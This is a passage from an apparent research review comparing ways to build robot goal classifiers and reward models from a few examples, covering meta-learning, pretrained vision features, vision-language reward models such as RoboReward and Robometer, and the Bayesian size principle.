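RoboCLIP did much worse in a later test. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona et al., 2026) used it as a baseline on four simulated tasks, including fitting a nut onto a peg and closing a box. Policies trained with RoboCLIP's reward solved none of them, while policies trained with the true reward peaked at 60 to 80% success. These tasks are harder than the drawers and buttons in the original experiments, and RoboReward, a much newer model fine-tuned on robot videos, failed on them too. The result suggests that RoboCLIP's early success depended on easy tasks, but it doesn't settle what current video features could do, since S3D dates from 2018.

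### How much of meta-learning is feature learning?

MAML, the method behind FLO, adjusts the whole network for each new task. *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (2019) investigates which of these adjustments matter by freezing layers and examining the network's internal features. The features hardly change during adaptation, so most of MAML's success comes from features that were already useful beforehand. This led to ANIL, a simplified version that adapts only the last layer. According to *Meta-ticket* (2022), which reviews this debate, ANIL performs about as well as MAML.

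If the same holds for goal classifiers, FLO may be closer to the distance-to-average classifier than it looks. Suppose that only the last layer adapts, so the predicted probability of success is

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\big(\mathbf{w}\cdot\phi(\mathbf{o}) + b\big),$$

and that the weights $\mathbf{w}$ start at zero, as in the earlier example with the fork and the arm. One gradient step of size $\alpha$ on $K$ successes then gives

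$$\mathbf{w}' = s\,\mathbf{c}, \qquad b' = b + s, \qquad s = \alpha K\,\big(1 - \sigma(b)\big),$$

where $\mathbf{c}$ is again the average embedding of the successes. The adapted classifier gives an image a probability above one half if

$$\mathbf{c}\cdot\phi(\mathbf{o}) > -1 - \frac{b}{s}.$$

This compares the image with the average success, using a dot product instead of a distance. If all embeddings have the same length, the dot product and the distance rank images identically. In the fork example, $b$ was $-2$ and $s$ was 1.76, which puts the threshold at 0.14. The similarity to the average is 1 for a fork on the right and $-1$ for a fork on the left.

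In this simplified version, meta-training supplies the features $\phi$ and the starting bias $b$, which sets the threshold. Pretraining on images or videos might supply the features instead, but it doesn't supply the bias, because it never involves judging whether a robot has finished its task.

MAML's features barely change during adaptation, but they come from meta-training on tasks similar to the test tasks, so this feature reuse doesn't show that features from cooking videos would do equally well. BOIL, a variant that reverses ANIL by freezing the last layer and adapting the layers below it, beats both MAML and ANIL when the test data come from a different dataset than the training data. *Meta-ticket* takes this as a sign that reusing features may not be the best strategy for unfamiliar tasks, which are the ones a household robot would keep encountering.

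Other evidence comes from comparing meta-learners with ordinary training followed by a simple classifier. Chen and colleagues (a different group from DVD's) proposed a strong version of this baseline in 2019, and Cao and colleagues tested it on birds, mouse cell types and news articles. The table gives accuracy with one and five examples per class.

| Method | Birds | Cell types | News articles |
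|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, then fine-tuning | 61.4% / 80.2% | 65.3% / 82.1% | 48.2% / 64.3% |
| MAML | 52.8% / 74.4% | 50.4% / 57.4% | 45.0% / 60.5% |
| Prototypical network | 57.1% / 76.1% | 64.5% / 82.5% | 58.3% / 75.1% |
| COMET | 67.9% / 85.3% | 79.4% / 91.7% | 71.5% / 89.8% |

Fine-tuning beats MAML in all six comparisons, by 3 to 25 percentage points, so the fine-tuning baseline in the original MAML experiments was probably too weak. FLO's tests had no fine-tuning baseline.

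However, the table doesn't show that meta-learning in general is unnecessary. Prototypical networks are meta-trained too, and they beat fine-tuning by about ten points on news articles. COMET, Cao and colleagues' method, is also a meta-learner and has the best result in every column. It computes a separate prototype for each part of the input, such as a bird's beak or wing, and adds up the distances to these prototypes. Adding only the beak to the whole image improved a prototypical network's accuracy on birds by 10% with one example and 5% with five.

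COMET's result suggests a remedy for the example with 100 features. A robot could compare only the parts of the picture that show the fork and the plate, not the arm. But it would need a way to identify the relevant parts, and in COMET's test on bird images, people had already marked the parts in every image.

### Why object features may miss the goal

To recognise a bird species, a network should ignore where the bird is in the picture. In the fork task, however, the successes and failures contain the same fork and plate, and only the positions of these objects differ. Training on object categories therefore encourages a network to discard the information that determines whether the fork task has succeeded.

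Common image networks such as ResNet-50 add to the problem by averaging their features over all positions in the image as their last step. A fork on the left and a fork on the right can therefore produce similar embeddings. Some information about position survives, because each feature responds to a large area. FLO's list of feature positions avoids this loss.

Fine details are even harder to detect. If a camera image covers 60 cm of table at the usual input size of 224 by 224 pixels, each pixel covers about 2.7 mm. A peg that stops 5 mm above the bottom of its hole then differs from a finished insertion by about two pixels. A ResNet-50 averages its final features over 49 positions, each covering more than 8 cm. A large change in lighting could easily alter the embedding more than the two-pixel difference does.

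The details may often still be in the pretrained embedding even when a simple distance fails to use them, as Hu and colleagues found with object positions. But a classifier has to learn to extract those details. PAKT's classifier does so for industrial insertions using thousands of labelled images per task, and someone with five photographs has far less data.

The main experiments with DVD, VIP and RoboCLIP each specify a task with a single video, image or phrase, and judge the reward by what the robot then achieves. They don't measure how often a classifier built from five success photographs would accept a failure, so the simplest use of pretrained features remains largely untested on robots. DVD's design seems the most promising starting point, since it takes broad features from human videos and learns from other tasks how to compare them. Training a similar comparison network on FLO's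 122 object tasks, with VIP features as input, would show how much a few thousand labelled photographs add to good pretrained features.

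## General vision-language reward models given a few examples

A vision-language reward model takes its goal from an instruction such as "put the fork to the right of the plate", which specifies what matters in the scene, while success photographs and pretrained features do not.

General vision-language reward models are appealing because a single model could serve nearly every task. The model learns what forks are and what "to the right of" means from pretraining on internet data. Researchers then train it once on a very large number of robot attempts so that it also learns what failure looks like. For each new task, the user then provides one sentence and perhaps a few examples to settle details, such as how far inside the box counts as inside.

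*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for this view. They let a real robot arm practise with rewards from their model, which received an instruction but no examples of the task. The model's output also determined when an attempt counted as finished, so people only had to reset the scene. Within 45 minutes, the arm's success rate rose from 20% to 85%.

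A user who does have examples can put them in the prompt, have a second model use them to rewrite the instruction, or use them as data for light fine-tuning. Researchers also train a reward model on a few demonstrations of each of many other tasks, and then specify the new task by instruction alone.

### RoboReward and the shortage of failures

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker et al., 2026) fine-tunes an open vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, to score a video of a whole attempt from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means no change towards the goal, 3 means good progress with a major requirement unmet, 4 means one minor requirement is unmet, and 5 means the task is complete.

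They chose this scale after an experiment on three simulated tasks. Robots learned faster from a model fine-tuned to output progress than from one fine-tuned to output success or failure, and the progress model worked nearly as well as the simulator's true reward. This suggests that a plain goal classifier is not the best reward when its judgements are imperfect. A five-level score can still serve as a goal classifier if only a 5 counts as success.

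Most of the training videos come from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of about a million robot demonstrations, nearly all of them successful. Lee and colleagues therefore create failed examples without filming any. They have a language model write a different instruction for an existing video. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success for "place pepper in the shelf" and a complete failure for "clean the pot on the stove". They also cut successful videos short, before the task is done. Another vision-language model then checks each new label and discards the doubtful ones. The relabeling resembles the reuse of rope shapes as failures in FLO.

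Real failures come from RoboArena, a collection of robot trials that people scored. The full training set has 45,072 scored videos. The test set has 2,831 videos with instructions that were not in the training data, and a person verified every label. The table gives the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and correct scores.

| Model | Whole benchmark | RoboArena videos only |
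|---|---|---|
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion, before fine-tuning | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion, before fine-tuning | 1.032 | 0.929 |

For comparison, always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2 if the five scores were equally common. A small specialised model beats much larger general ones, but its lead over GPT-5 mini is only 0.026, and the general models date from 2025.

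The benchmark also favours RoboReward, because most of the benchmark's failures were manufactured by the same procedure as the failures in the training data. Fine-tuning reduced the larger model's error by 0.23 on Open X-Embodiment, but by only 0.08 on RoboArena, where the failures are real. When Lee and colleagues trained the smaller model without manufactured failures, its overall error rose from 0.845 to 1.450, while its error on RoboArena stayed about the same (0.797). They conclude that the manufactured failures provide breadth that RoboArena lacks, since it has only one type of robot. A less favourable explanation is that a model whose Open X-Embodiment training videos are all successes learns to give every video from that dataset a 5, and the manufactured failures mostly correct this error.

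Lee and colleagues used the larger model's scores as the reward for training a real robot arm on two tasks that weren't in the model's training data, and tested each resulting policy 20 times. Success rose from 5% to 50% for moving a toy monkey onto a towel, and from 10% to 80% for opening a drawer. When a person gave the rewards instead, the robot reached 75% and 90%. With rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics, it reached only 10% and 45%.

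### Robometer and comparisons between attempts

A successful video that stops early is only a rough imitation of a failed attempt. Real failures are plentiful in robotics laboratories, but it is hard to label their progress. If a robot lifts a cup, drops it and pushes it further away, there is no obvious percentage to assign to each frame. Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by training their model, Robometer, to compare two attempts as well as to score one. Its loss has three parts:

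$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prog}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{succ}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}.$$

The progress loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{prog}}$ uses mainly successful demonstrations, in which frame $t$ of $T$ has the target $t/T$. The success loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{succ}}$ trains a separate output to be 1 on the last frame of a demonstration and 0 before it, which makes that output a goal classifier. The preference loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ trains the model to pick the video that better fulfils the instruction. For this, it only has to be known that one attempt is better than the other, and Liang and colleagues construct such pairs automatically:

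- They pair a success with a failure, or with a less complete attempt, at the same task.
- They pair videos of different tasks and use the instruction of one of them. The video of the other task loses and has a progress target of 0 throughout.
- They pair part of a successful video with a version that runs backwards at the end, so that the robot seems to undo its work.

The model receives eight frames from each video, whatever its length, because it could otherwise learn to prefer the longer video. The training data consist of over a million recordings from 21 types of robot, as well as videos of people.

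For the main test, Liang and colleagues recorded 976 new videos at three institutions and measured how well each model ranks failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. They used Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Robometer reached 0.64, or 82% of pairs in the right order if there are no ties. The two versions of RoboReward reached 0.50 and 0.47. Ties probably lower RoboReward's results slightly, since it can give only five different scores.

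Most of the lead comes from the data. Robometer scored 0.55 when Liang and colleagues trained it on RoboReward's smaller dataset, so the training method accounts for about 0.05 of the advantage over the version of equal size, and the additional data for 0.09. They also trained reduced versions:

| Version | Kendall's $\tau$ |
|---|---|
| Progress on successful videos only | 0.31 |
| With comparisons, but without failed attempts | 0.54 |
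| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.64 |
| All the data, with a smaller network on frozen image features | 0.01 |

In the last row, a reward network built on frozen pretrained features and trained on a million recordings ranked new attempts no better than chance, whereas a fine-tuned vision-language model did well. The first has 500 million parameters and the second has 4 billion, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. But it suggests that more robot data can't easily make up for a weaker starting model.

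Robometer can also handle tasks with several stages, much like FLO's chained classifiers. In a two-stage task on the real arm, the robot moved on to the next stage when Robometer classified the current one as successful. The success rate rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer but stayed at 20% with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave its highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended stages too early.

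### Demonstrations in the prompt

Neither RoboReward nor Robometer needs an example of the new task. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of adding examples to the prompt of a general model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, without further training. Their method is called Generative Value Learning (GVL).

GVL takes 30 frames from a video and prompts the model for a completion percentage for each. If the frames are in their original order, the model tends to output steadily rising numbers whatever the robot does, because order alone is enough to produce a plausible answer. Ma and colleagues therefore shuffle the frames, so that the model has to judge each one by its content. They leave the first frame identified as the start, since many videos would make equal sense in reverse, such as a drawer opening or closing. With an instruction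 $\ell$ and shuffled frames $o_{\tilde 1},\dots,o_{\tilde T}$, the estimates are

$$v_{\tilde 1},\dots,v_{\tilde T} = \text{VLM}\big(o_{\tilde 1},\dots,o_{\tilde T};\ \ell,\ o_1\big).$$

To add an example, the user puts shuffled frames from a demonstration before these frames, with the correct percentage next to each one. Nobody has to label the demonstration by hand, because each percentage is the frame's position in the video.

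Ma and colleagues scored GVL by the rank correlation between its estimates and the true order of the frames in successful videos. They used 250 difficult tasks for a two-armed robot, such as folding a dress or taking gears off a board. The median correlation was 0.12 with the instruction alone and 0.37 with one demonstration. On 13 of the tasks, they tried up to five demonstrations, and the average kept improving.

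Demonstrations of other tasks and videos of people doing the same task also helped. So a demonstration in the prompt does more than specify the goal, and may also show the model what kind of answer to give or how progress usually looks from that camera.

A model that can order every frame of a dress being folded may still be unable to tell a finished fold from a nearly finished one. Ma and colleagues also tested GVL as a success detector, on six simulated tasks that the robot completed about half the time. They classified an attempt as successful if the rank correlation was at least 0.5. One demonstration raised accuracy only from 71% to 75%, but it reduced the share of failures among the accepted attempts from 29% to 15%. That is a large gain for a reward, where false positives do the most harm. Still, the rule measures success only indirectly, so a robot that carried the fork smoothly to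 the wrong side of the plate might pass if the estimates rose steadily along the way.

### Rewriting the instruction

Demo2Reward, a method from Gumbsch and colleagues, uses demonstrations to improve the wording of the reward model's instruction. The reward model, an unmodified Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters, receives the instruction and five frames from an attempt, and answers 1 for success or 0 for failure. A second vision-language model writes the instructions.

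The user supplies three demonstrations in simulation, or ten on the real robot, and marks when the task is complete in each one. Demo2Reward cuts each demonstration into clips that all start at its first step but end at successively later ones. It labels clips that end before completion as failures and the rest as successes, so a few demonstrations produce hundreds of labelled clips.

1. The second model receives a labelled demonstration, the current instruction, its error rates and five clips that the reward model misjudged.
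2. It explains in a few sentences what might be wrong with the instruction and writes a new version.
3. The reward model judges all the clips using the new version.
4. If the score improves, the new version replaces the old one.

After 100 rounds, the best instruction stays fixed while the robot learns. The score of an instruction $p$ is

$$\text{TNR}(p) + 0.01\,\text{TPR}(p),$$

where TNR is the share of failures that the reward model rejects and TPR is the share of successes that it accepts. Rejecting one more percent of the failures thus counts as much as going from accepting no successes to accepting all of them. An instruction that rejects everything already scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, and the search rarely recovers once it finds one. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore run it ten times, with two different models as the writer, and keep the best result. Even so, the winning instruction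 for placing a nut on a peg rejected 85% of the successful clips.

Gumbsch and colleagues tested Demo2Reward on the four simulated tasks on which RoboCLIP and RoboReward had failed, using the same learning algorithm throughout. The same reward model had some success on some tasks with the original instruction, as did GVL. RoboReward still failed on two of the tasks when the researchers used its raw scores or counted a 4 or 5 as success, perhaps because its training videos show real robots and not simulated ones. Demo2Reward did better than all of these, with success rates up to 40% higher, and did nearly as well as the true reward at pushing a mug under a coffee machine. On a real arm that had to put a lid on a pot, it matched a reward based on the measured position of the robot's hand.

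The comparison is less fair to GVL than it looks. Gumbsch and colleagues ran GVL on Qwen3-VL with 32 billion parameters instead of Gemini, gave it fewer frames, and used the percentage for the last frame as the reward. Their result shows that GVL doesn't work well in that form, but it is weak evidence about the version Ma and colleagues tested.

Gumbsch and colleagues also tried putting a demonstration in the prompt of their success detector. On both tasks they tested, the robot learned less well than with the instruction alone. Adding written reasoning, adding the full video, or providing only the final frame also made the results worse. They suspect that a long prompt makes it harder for the model to judge success.

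This seems to contradict the gains with GVL, but the experiments differ. Ma and colleagues used a much larger model designed for long inputs, labelled every frame of the demonstration with a percentage, and mostly measured the ordering of frames. Gumbsch and colleagues gave a small model an unlabelled successful video and measured what a robot learned. For a small open model, then, using a few demonstrations to improve the instruction seems to work better than adding them to the prompt. Neither group tested five photographs of finished outcomes, the kind of input FLO uses, so it is unclear how well such photographs would work in the prompt of a strong current model.

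### What the rewritten instructions contain

A careful person might make many of the same changes. For example, the original instruction was "Cover the pot with the lid". The new one requires the lid to rest on the pot and cover the opening, without tilting and without the gripper holding it. This excludes the moment when the robot is still lowering the lid, which a model could easily mistake for success.

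Other instructions rely on details that have nothing to do with the task. The selected instruction for the mug requires a small green dot near the spout of the coffee machine, and the one for pulling a box with a stick requires the box to be next to a green ball. The dot and the ball are probably markers that the simulator draws at the goal position, and a real kitchen doesn't have them. The stick instruction also calls the blue stick red. Gumbsch and colleagues argue that incorrect descriptions like this can work better than correct ones because they match how the model perceives the image.

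Two further searches, on the task of closing a box with its lid, gave more worrying results. One produced an instruction that requires the box to be closed and also lifted off the table. The other produced an instruction that requires a lifted box with a green dot on top and doesn't mention the lid. Yet robots trained with the different instructions reached similar success rates, so these cues must have been present often enough when the box was really closed.

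The search makes such accidents likely. For each task, it scores about 1,000 instructions on clips from three demonstrations and keeps the best one, so anything that happens to accompany success in all three can help an instruction get selected. Gumbsch and colleagues acknowledge that the result could overfit if the camera view or other visual conditions change, and propose using several viewpoints or penalising instructions that stray far from the original. A simpler precaution would be to hold out a few demonstrations and use them to choose among the ten winning instructions, although this wouldn't expose a marker that appears in every scene.

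### Light fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, usually by training a small set of added weights so that training fits on one graphics processor. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Robometer this way on RoboFAC, a dataset of robot failures and corrections, and Kendall's $\tau$ rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The original Qwen3-VL, fine-tuned on the same data, reached only 0.07. It learned that progress rises over the course of a successful video, but it still gave successes and failures almost identical scores.

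As with MAML, training on related tasks first makes the same new data far more useful. But RoboFAC has about 11,000 recordings, so it doesn't show how well this works with a handful of examples. *ProcVLM* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports adapting a progress model to RoboFAC with one-shot data, which is closer to what a household user could provide.

### A few demonstrations of many other tasks

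Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, collect demonstrations in the place where the robot will work, but not of the task that it will have to learn. In simulation, they used five demonstrations of each of 20 Meta-World tasks, 100 in total, and added about 356,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment. The reward model $R$ uses frozen image and text features, with a small trainable network on top. For a video $o_{1:T}$ with instruction $z$ and an unrelated video $o'_{1:T}$, the basic loss is

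$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(R(o_{1:t},z)-\frac{t}{T}\Big)^2 + \sum_{t=1}^{T}R(o'_{1:t},z)^2,$$

so the predicted progress should rise when the video matches the instruction and stay at zero when it doesn't.

Zhang and colleagues imitate failures by rewinding videos, an idea that Robometer later adopted. For example, in a ten-frame demonstration, the robot might reach for a cup and grasp it at frame 6. The rewound version shows frames 1 to 6 and then 5, 4 and 3, so it looks as if the robot dropped the cup. The targets rise to 0.6 and then fall back to 0.3.

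A new task then needs only an instruction. Zhang and colleagues tested eight tasks that look similar to the training tasks but require different movements, such as closing a door after training on opening one. They chose only tasks on which the robot already behaved reasonably before practising. After 100,000 steps of practice, the interquartile mean success rate (the average of the middle half of the results) was 79%, compared with about 40% for the best alternative reward. On a real robot with two arms, an hour of practice raised average success on five tasks from 12% to 68%.

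ReWiND guides the robot but isn't a goal classifier. During practice, the robot also received a bonus whenever a separate signal indicated success, and a person provided that signal for the real robot. Zhang and colleagues explain that they couldn't replace the signal with a threshold on the learned reward, because the reward's range varies between new tasks. FLO's threshold has the same calibration problem. The robot learned almost nothing from the success signal alone, though, so most of its improvement came from the progress estimates.

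For a small model like ReWiND, a large amount of outside data doesn't replace a modest amount of data from the right setting. With all its training data, ReWiND's rank correlation for failed, nearly successful and successful attempts was 0.82. This fell only to 0.76 without the 356,000 outside recordings, but to 0.18 without the 100 local demonstrations. Robometer's results suggest that a large pretrained model with far more failures in its training data depends less on local data, but nobody has repeated this test with Robometer.

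### How this compares with meta-learning

Like FLO, these systems are trained broadly on other tasks and then given a little information about the new one. ReWiND is the most similar because it learns from a few examples of each of many tasks and draws negatives from other tasks. But FLO's meta-training prepares the network to learn well from five photographs, while RoboReward, Robometer and ReWiND are trained to be accurate immediately and aren't prepared to learn from examples later.

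FLO needs an adaptation step because the same photograph can be a success for one task and a failure for its mirror image. An instruction such as "fork to the right of the plate" removes this conflict by giving the photograph only one correct label. Language therefore largely replaces the adaptation step, and the model relies less on examples.

Examples can do more than sharpen a reward. In Gumbsch and colleagues' tests on the mug task, the robot learned little from the reward without demonstrations, but three demonstrations brought the reward close to the true one without changing the reward model's weights. Adapting the words instead of a network also makes mistakes easier to find and fix. A user who reads that the mug needs a green dot beside it can delete that requirement, but the same mistake would be very hard to find in FLO's adapted weights.

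## Whether success examples alone can settle the goal

Xie and colleagues describe success examples as, in a sense, "the minimal piece of information needed to convey a task goal". But five photographs of a fork to the right of a plate also fit "fork near the plate", "fork on the table" and any other goal based on something the pictures happen to share, such as a cup in the background.

Success examples can rule out a goal that is too narrow, but not one that is too wide. If one photograph of a success has no cup in it, the goal can't require a cup. But "fork near the plate" accepts every picture that "fork to the right of the plate" accepts, so if the second is the true goal, no number of successes will rule out the first. Ruling it out takes an example of failure or information from outside the examples.

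### Where each method gets its prior

The outside information is a prior over possible goals. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007), a psychology paper on how people learn a word from a few examples, explains why every learner needs one. If a learner considers all possible sets of objects equally plausible as the word's meaning, the best explanation of the examples is the set that contains them and nothing else. A robot's goal classifier would then accept the user's five photographs and reject every other picture.

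FLO takes its prior from the labelled successes and failures of earlier tasks. If those tasks all involve directions, such as left or right, the network will tend to infer a direction from the photographs. This helps when the user wants the fork on the right, but not when anywhere near the plate would do.

With pretrained features, the prior lies in the distances between embeddings, which are fixed before anyone chooses a task. A classifier that compares each image with the average embedding of the success examples, using a fixed threshold, also ignores how much the examples vary. Two sets of photographs with the same average embedding produce the same classifier, even if one set shows the fork in five places and the other in only one.

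Vision-language models get most of their prior from the instruction. Feng and colleagues demonstrate this with ProcVLM, their model that estimates a task's progress from images and text. They gave it the same video with two instructions, one to put an apple into a basket and the other to do that and then move the basket to the upper corner. The progress estimates changed with the instruction.

Verbal instructions are ambiguous in other ways. "To the right of the plate" could mean right as seen by the camera or by someone sitting across the table, and it leaves open how close the fork has to be. One photograph of a correct placement shows which viewpoint is meant, and several varied ones give some idea of the acceptable distance.

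### Why examples favour the narrower goal

Successes can't rule out a goal that is too wide, but they can make it very improbable. Xu and Tenenbaum give each candidate goal $h$ a probability that depends on its prior $p(h)$ and on how well it predicts the $n$ examples $X$:

$$p(h\mid X) \propto p(X\mid h)\,p(h), \qquad p(X\mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{\text{size}(h)}\right)^{n}.$$

Here $\text{size}(h)$ is the number of arrangements the goal accepts. If the goal rejects any example, $p(X\mid h)$ is zero. The formula assumes that each example is drawn at random from all the arrangements that count as success. Xu and Tenenbaum call the resulting preference for narrower goals the size principle.

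Suppose that "fork to the right of the plate" covers 10% of possible arrangements and "fork near the plate" covers 40%, including all of the 10%. Five random examples that fit both goals favour the narrower one by

$$\left(\frac{40}{10}\right)^5 = 4^5 = 1{,}024 \text{ to } 1.$$

If the user had wanted the fork anywhere near the plate, five random successes would all show it on the right only about once in 1,024 sets. Xu and Tenenbaum call this kind of evidence a "suspicious coincidence".

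To judge a new image, the learner adds up the probabilities of all the goals that the image satisfies. If "near the plate" and "to the right of the plate" are equally plausible beforehand, a fork just to the left of the plate has a 20% probability of being a success after one photograph, 6% after two and 0.1% after five. Even if "near the plate" starts out a hundred times as plausible, the odds after five photographs are about ten to one in favour of "to the right of the plate".

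But the same arithmetic favours goals that include coincidental features of the examples. Suppose the arm is on the right in half of all arrangements and happens to be there in all five photographs. "Fork on the right and arm on the right" then covers 5% of arrangements instead of 10%, so the five photographs are $2^5 = 32$ times as likely under this goal as under the correct one.

In the earlier example with a hundred irrelevant features, about six take the same value in all five photographs by chance. If each of the six independently has a prior probability of 1 in 100 of being required, then after five photographs the probability that none of them is required is only 19%. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, it is 83%. So the learner's success depends heavily on knowing how rarely such features matter, which it can learn from earlier tasks.

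### What people infer from a few examples

Xu and Tenenbaum ran three experiments in which adults and four-year-olds learned new words for kinds of objects. As in the later study by Grant, Peterson and Griffiths, people who saw several examples from one narrow category, such as Dalmatians, mostly restricted the word to that category. Examples from several breeds of dog led people to apply the word to all dogs more readily than a single example did.

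Simpler theories have difficulty explaining why people restrict the word to Dalmatians. Three more Dalmatians don't contradict any meaning that the first one allowed, so a learner that only rules out contradicted meanings would still treat "dog" as just as likely a meaning as before. A learner that relies on correlations wouldn't narrow the meaning either, because the features of dogs and of Dalmatians are both present every time it hears the word.

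This shows that learning from successes alone is possible, but people had an advantage over a robot because they already knew a hierarchy of categories in which Dalmatians are dogs and dogs are animals. Xu and Tenenbaum built their model's candidate meanings from people's similarity ratings. Nobody has a comparable list of the goals a person might have for a kitchen table. The network that Grant, Peterson and Griffiths meta-trained only partly learned this behaviour from data.

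### When the photographs are not a random sample

A user might place the fork once and take five photographs without moving anything. The photographs count as only one random draw, so they favour "to the right" over "near" by only 4 to 1. A learner that treats them as five independent draws overstates the evidence by a factor of 256.

The error is more harmful when an even narrower goal fits the photographs. For example, "fork almost exactly at this spot" covers 0.1% of arrangements and might start out a million times less plausible than "to the right". If the photographs count as one draw, they raise its odds relative to "to the right" by a factor of 100, so it remains very unlikely. If they count as five, the factor is $100^5$, or ten billion, and the narrower goal ends up 10,000 times more plausible than "to the right". The resulting classifier would reject nearly every real success.

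People seem to partly consider where examples come from. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, studied how people decide whether a property of some things extends to others. Participants followed the size principle more often when the task made it explicit that the examples were a random sample from the category. Even then they didn't follow it consistently, so a robot that always applied the principle would draw firmer conclusions than people do.

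FLO builds in the assumption of random sampling, because meta-training always draws its five success images at random. The outer loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match how often images are successes, given examples drawn this way. Meta-training therefore pushes the network towards the Bayesian answer for random examples, but doesn't prepare it for five near-identical ones.

One remedy would be to include some near-identical sets in meta-training, so that the network learns to draw weaker conclusions from them. An easier one is to ask the user to move the plate, the fork and the arm between photographs. This takes perhaps a minute and helps any method that infers from the examples which features matter.

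### What failures add in ProcVLM's one-shot test

A failure rules out a goal that is too wide only if that goal would have accepted it. In the example with 10% and 40%, one random failure in three lies near the plate but not to its right, which eliminates "fork near the plate". Each of the other failures slightly favours the wrong goal, by 1.5 to 1, because a wider goal leaves fewer arrangements that count as failures. A deliberately chosen near miss, such as a fork just to the left of the plate, always eliminates the wider goal.

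Feng and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on adding failure examples. Their model, ProcVLM, is a two-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL. They trained it on about 400,000 robot recordings that another model had divided into steps. It first writes down which steps remain, then estimates how much of the task is complete.

They adapted the model to the real-robot part of RoboFAC in two ways. One version received a single successful recording of each task. The other also received one failed recording for every type of failure in that task. They tested both on all the remaining recordings, including some from camera angles that the examples may not have covered.

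To detect success, the model looked at the end of each recording, and an estimate above a fixed threshold counted as success. Feng and colleagues scored the results with the Matthews correlation coefficient,

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP\cdot TN - FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}},$$

where $TP$ and $TN$ are the numbers of correctly accepted successes and correctly rejected failures, and $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of false positives and wrongly rejected successes. A perfect classifier scores 1, and guessing gives about 0. They also measured how far the peak of the estimated progress was from the moment at which a person judged that the attempt had gone wrong, as a fraction of the recording's length.

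| Model | Examples | MCC (higher is better) | Error in locating the failure (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcVLM | None | 0.667 | 0.200 |
| ProcVLM | One success per task | 0.792 | 0.124 |
| ProcVLM | One success and one failure of each type | 0.805 | 0.119 |
| Robometer | None | 0.452 | 0.122 |
| Robometer | One success per task | 0.444 | 0.122 |
| Robometer | One success and one failure of each type | 0.449 | 0.122 |

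About 90% of ProcVLM's gain in MCC comes from the successful recording alone. If successes and failures were equally common and the model were equally accurate on both, its accuracy would rise from 83.3% to 89.6% with the successful recording, and to 90.3% when the failures were added. Feng and colleagues give no margins of error, so the further gain from the failures could be due to chance.

This result supports using only successes less strongly than it seems to, because the test is much easier than learning a goal from five photographs. ProcVLM also received an instruction, which excludes most of the wrong goals. Its one success was a complete recording, so it included many frames in which the task wasn't finished. Part of the gain may come from adapting to the robot and the room. Because MCC combines false positives and false negatives into one score, we can't tell whether the failed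 recordings reduced false positives.

ProcVLM's pretraining on other tasks raised its MCC by about 0.20, roughly fifteen times as much as the failed recordings did. Feng and colleagues also adapted the original Qwen3-VL, which lacks this pretraining, to the same successful recordings. When trained to write down the remaining steps first, as ProcVLM was, it reached an MCC of only 0.595. Skipping the written steps raised that to 0.685, still barely above ProcVLM's score without any examples.

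Robometer gained nothing from the examples, and its results all changed by less than 0.01. Feng and colleagues suggest that training on comparisons between attempts prepares a model less well for learning from a few demonstrations. But since the changes were so small, the fine-tuning may have had little effect on the model. Robometer also judged success from the end of each recording, although Liang and colleagues had trained it on frames from whole attempts. They had improved it considerably on RoboFAC with about 11,000 recordings, so it can learn from this kind of data when there is enough.

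### Asking the user about selected outcomes

Near misses are useful, but a user may not be able to anticipate the right ones. Singh and colleagues let the robot find them. At regular intervals during practice, the robot shows the user whichever image since the last question had the highest predicted probability of success, and the user says whether the task is complete.

Asking about the most uncertain image, the more common choice, didn't work well in their tests. A reward mainly has to avoid false positives, because the policy will exploit them, and only images with high scores can be false positives. If the classifier has learned "fork near the plate", the robot will eventually put the fork on the left and ask about it. A single "no" from the user then rules out the wrong goal, whereas five random successes only make it improbable.

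Singh and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm with three tasks: pushing a mug onto a coaster, draping a cloth over a box, and putting a book into an empty slot on a shelf. Each task started with 80 success images. The table gives success rates over ten trials.

| Method | Mug | Cloth | Book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With questions | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| With the robot's own attempts as failures | 0% | 100% | 60% |
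| With both | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Number of questions | 25 | 50 | 75 |

The combined method uses only the "yes" answers, because it already treats everything the robot does as a failure. For the mug task, the questions therefore added at most 25 successes to the original 80, yet the success rate rose from 0% to 100%. The new images probably helped because they showed successes the robot had reached itself, which the method would otherwise have used only as examples of failure. This suggests that the choice of successes can matter more than their number. But each task was tested only ten times, and in simulation the questions-only and attempts-only methods both varied a lot between training runs.

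Eighty images is also far more than a few-shot method should need. In simulation, Singh and colleagues started with ten per task, and the combined method solved or nearly solved the mug-pushing and door-opening tasks in all five runs. It did much better than the alternatives at picking up a ball.

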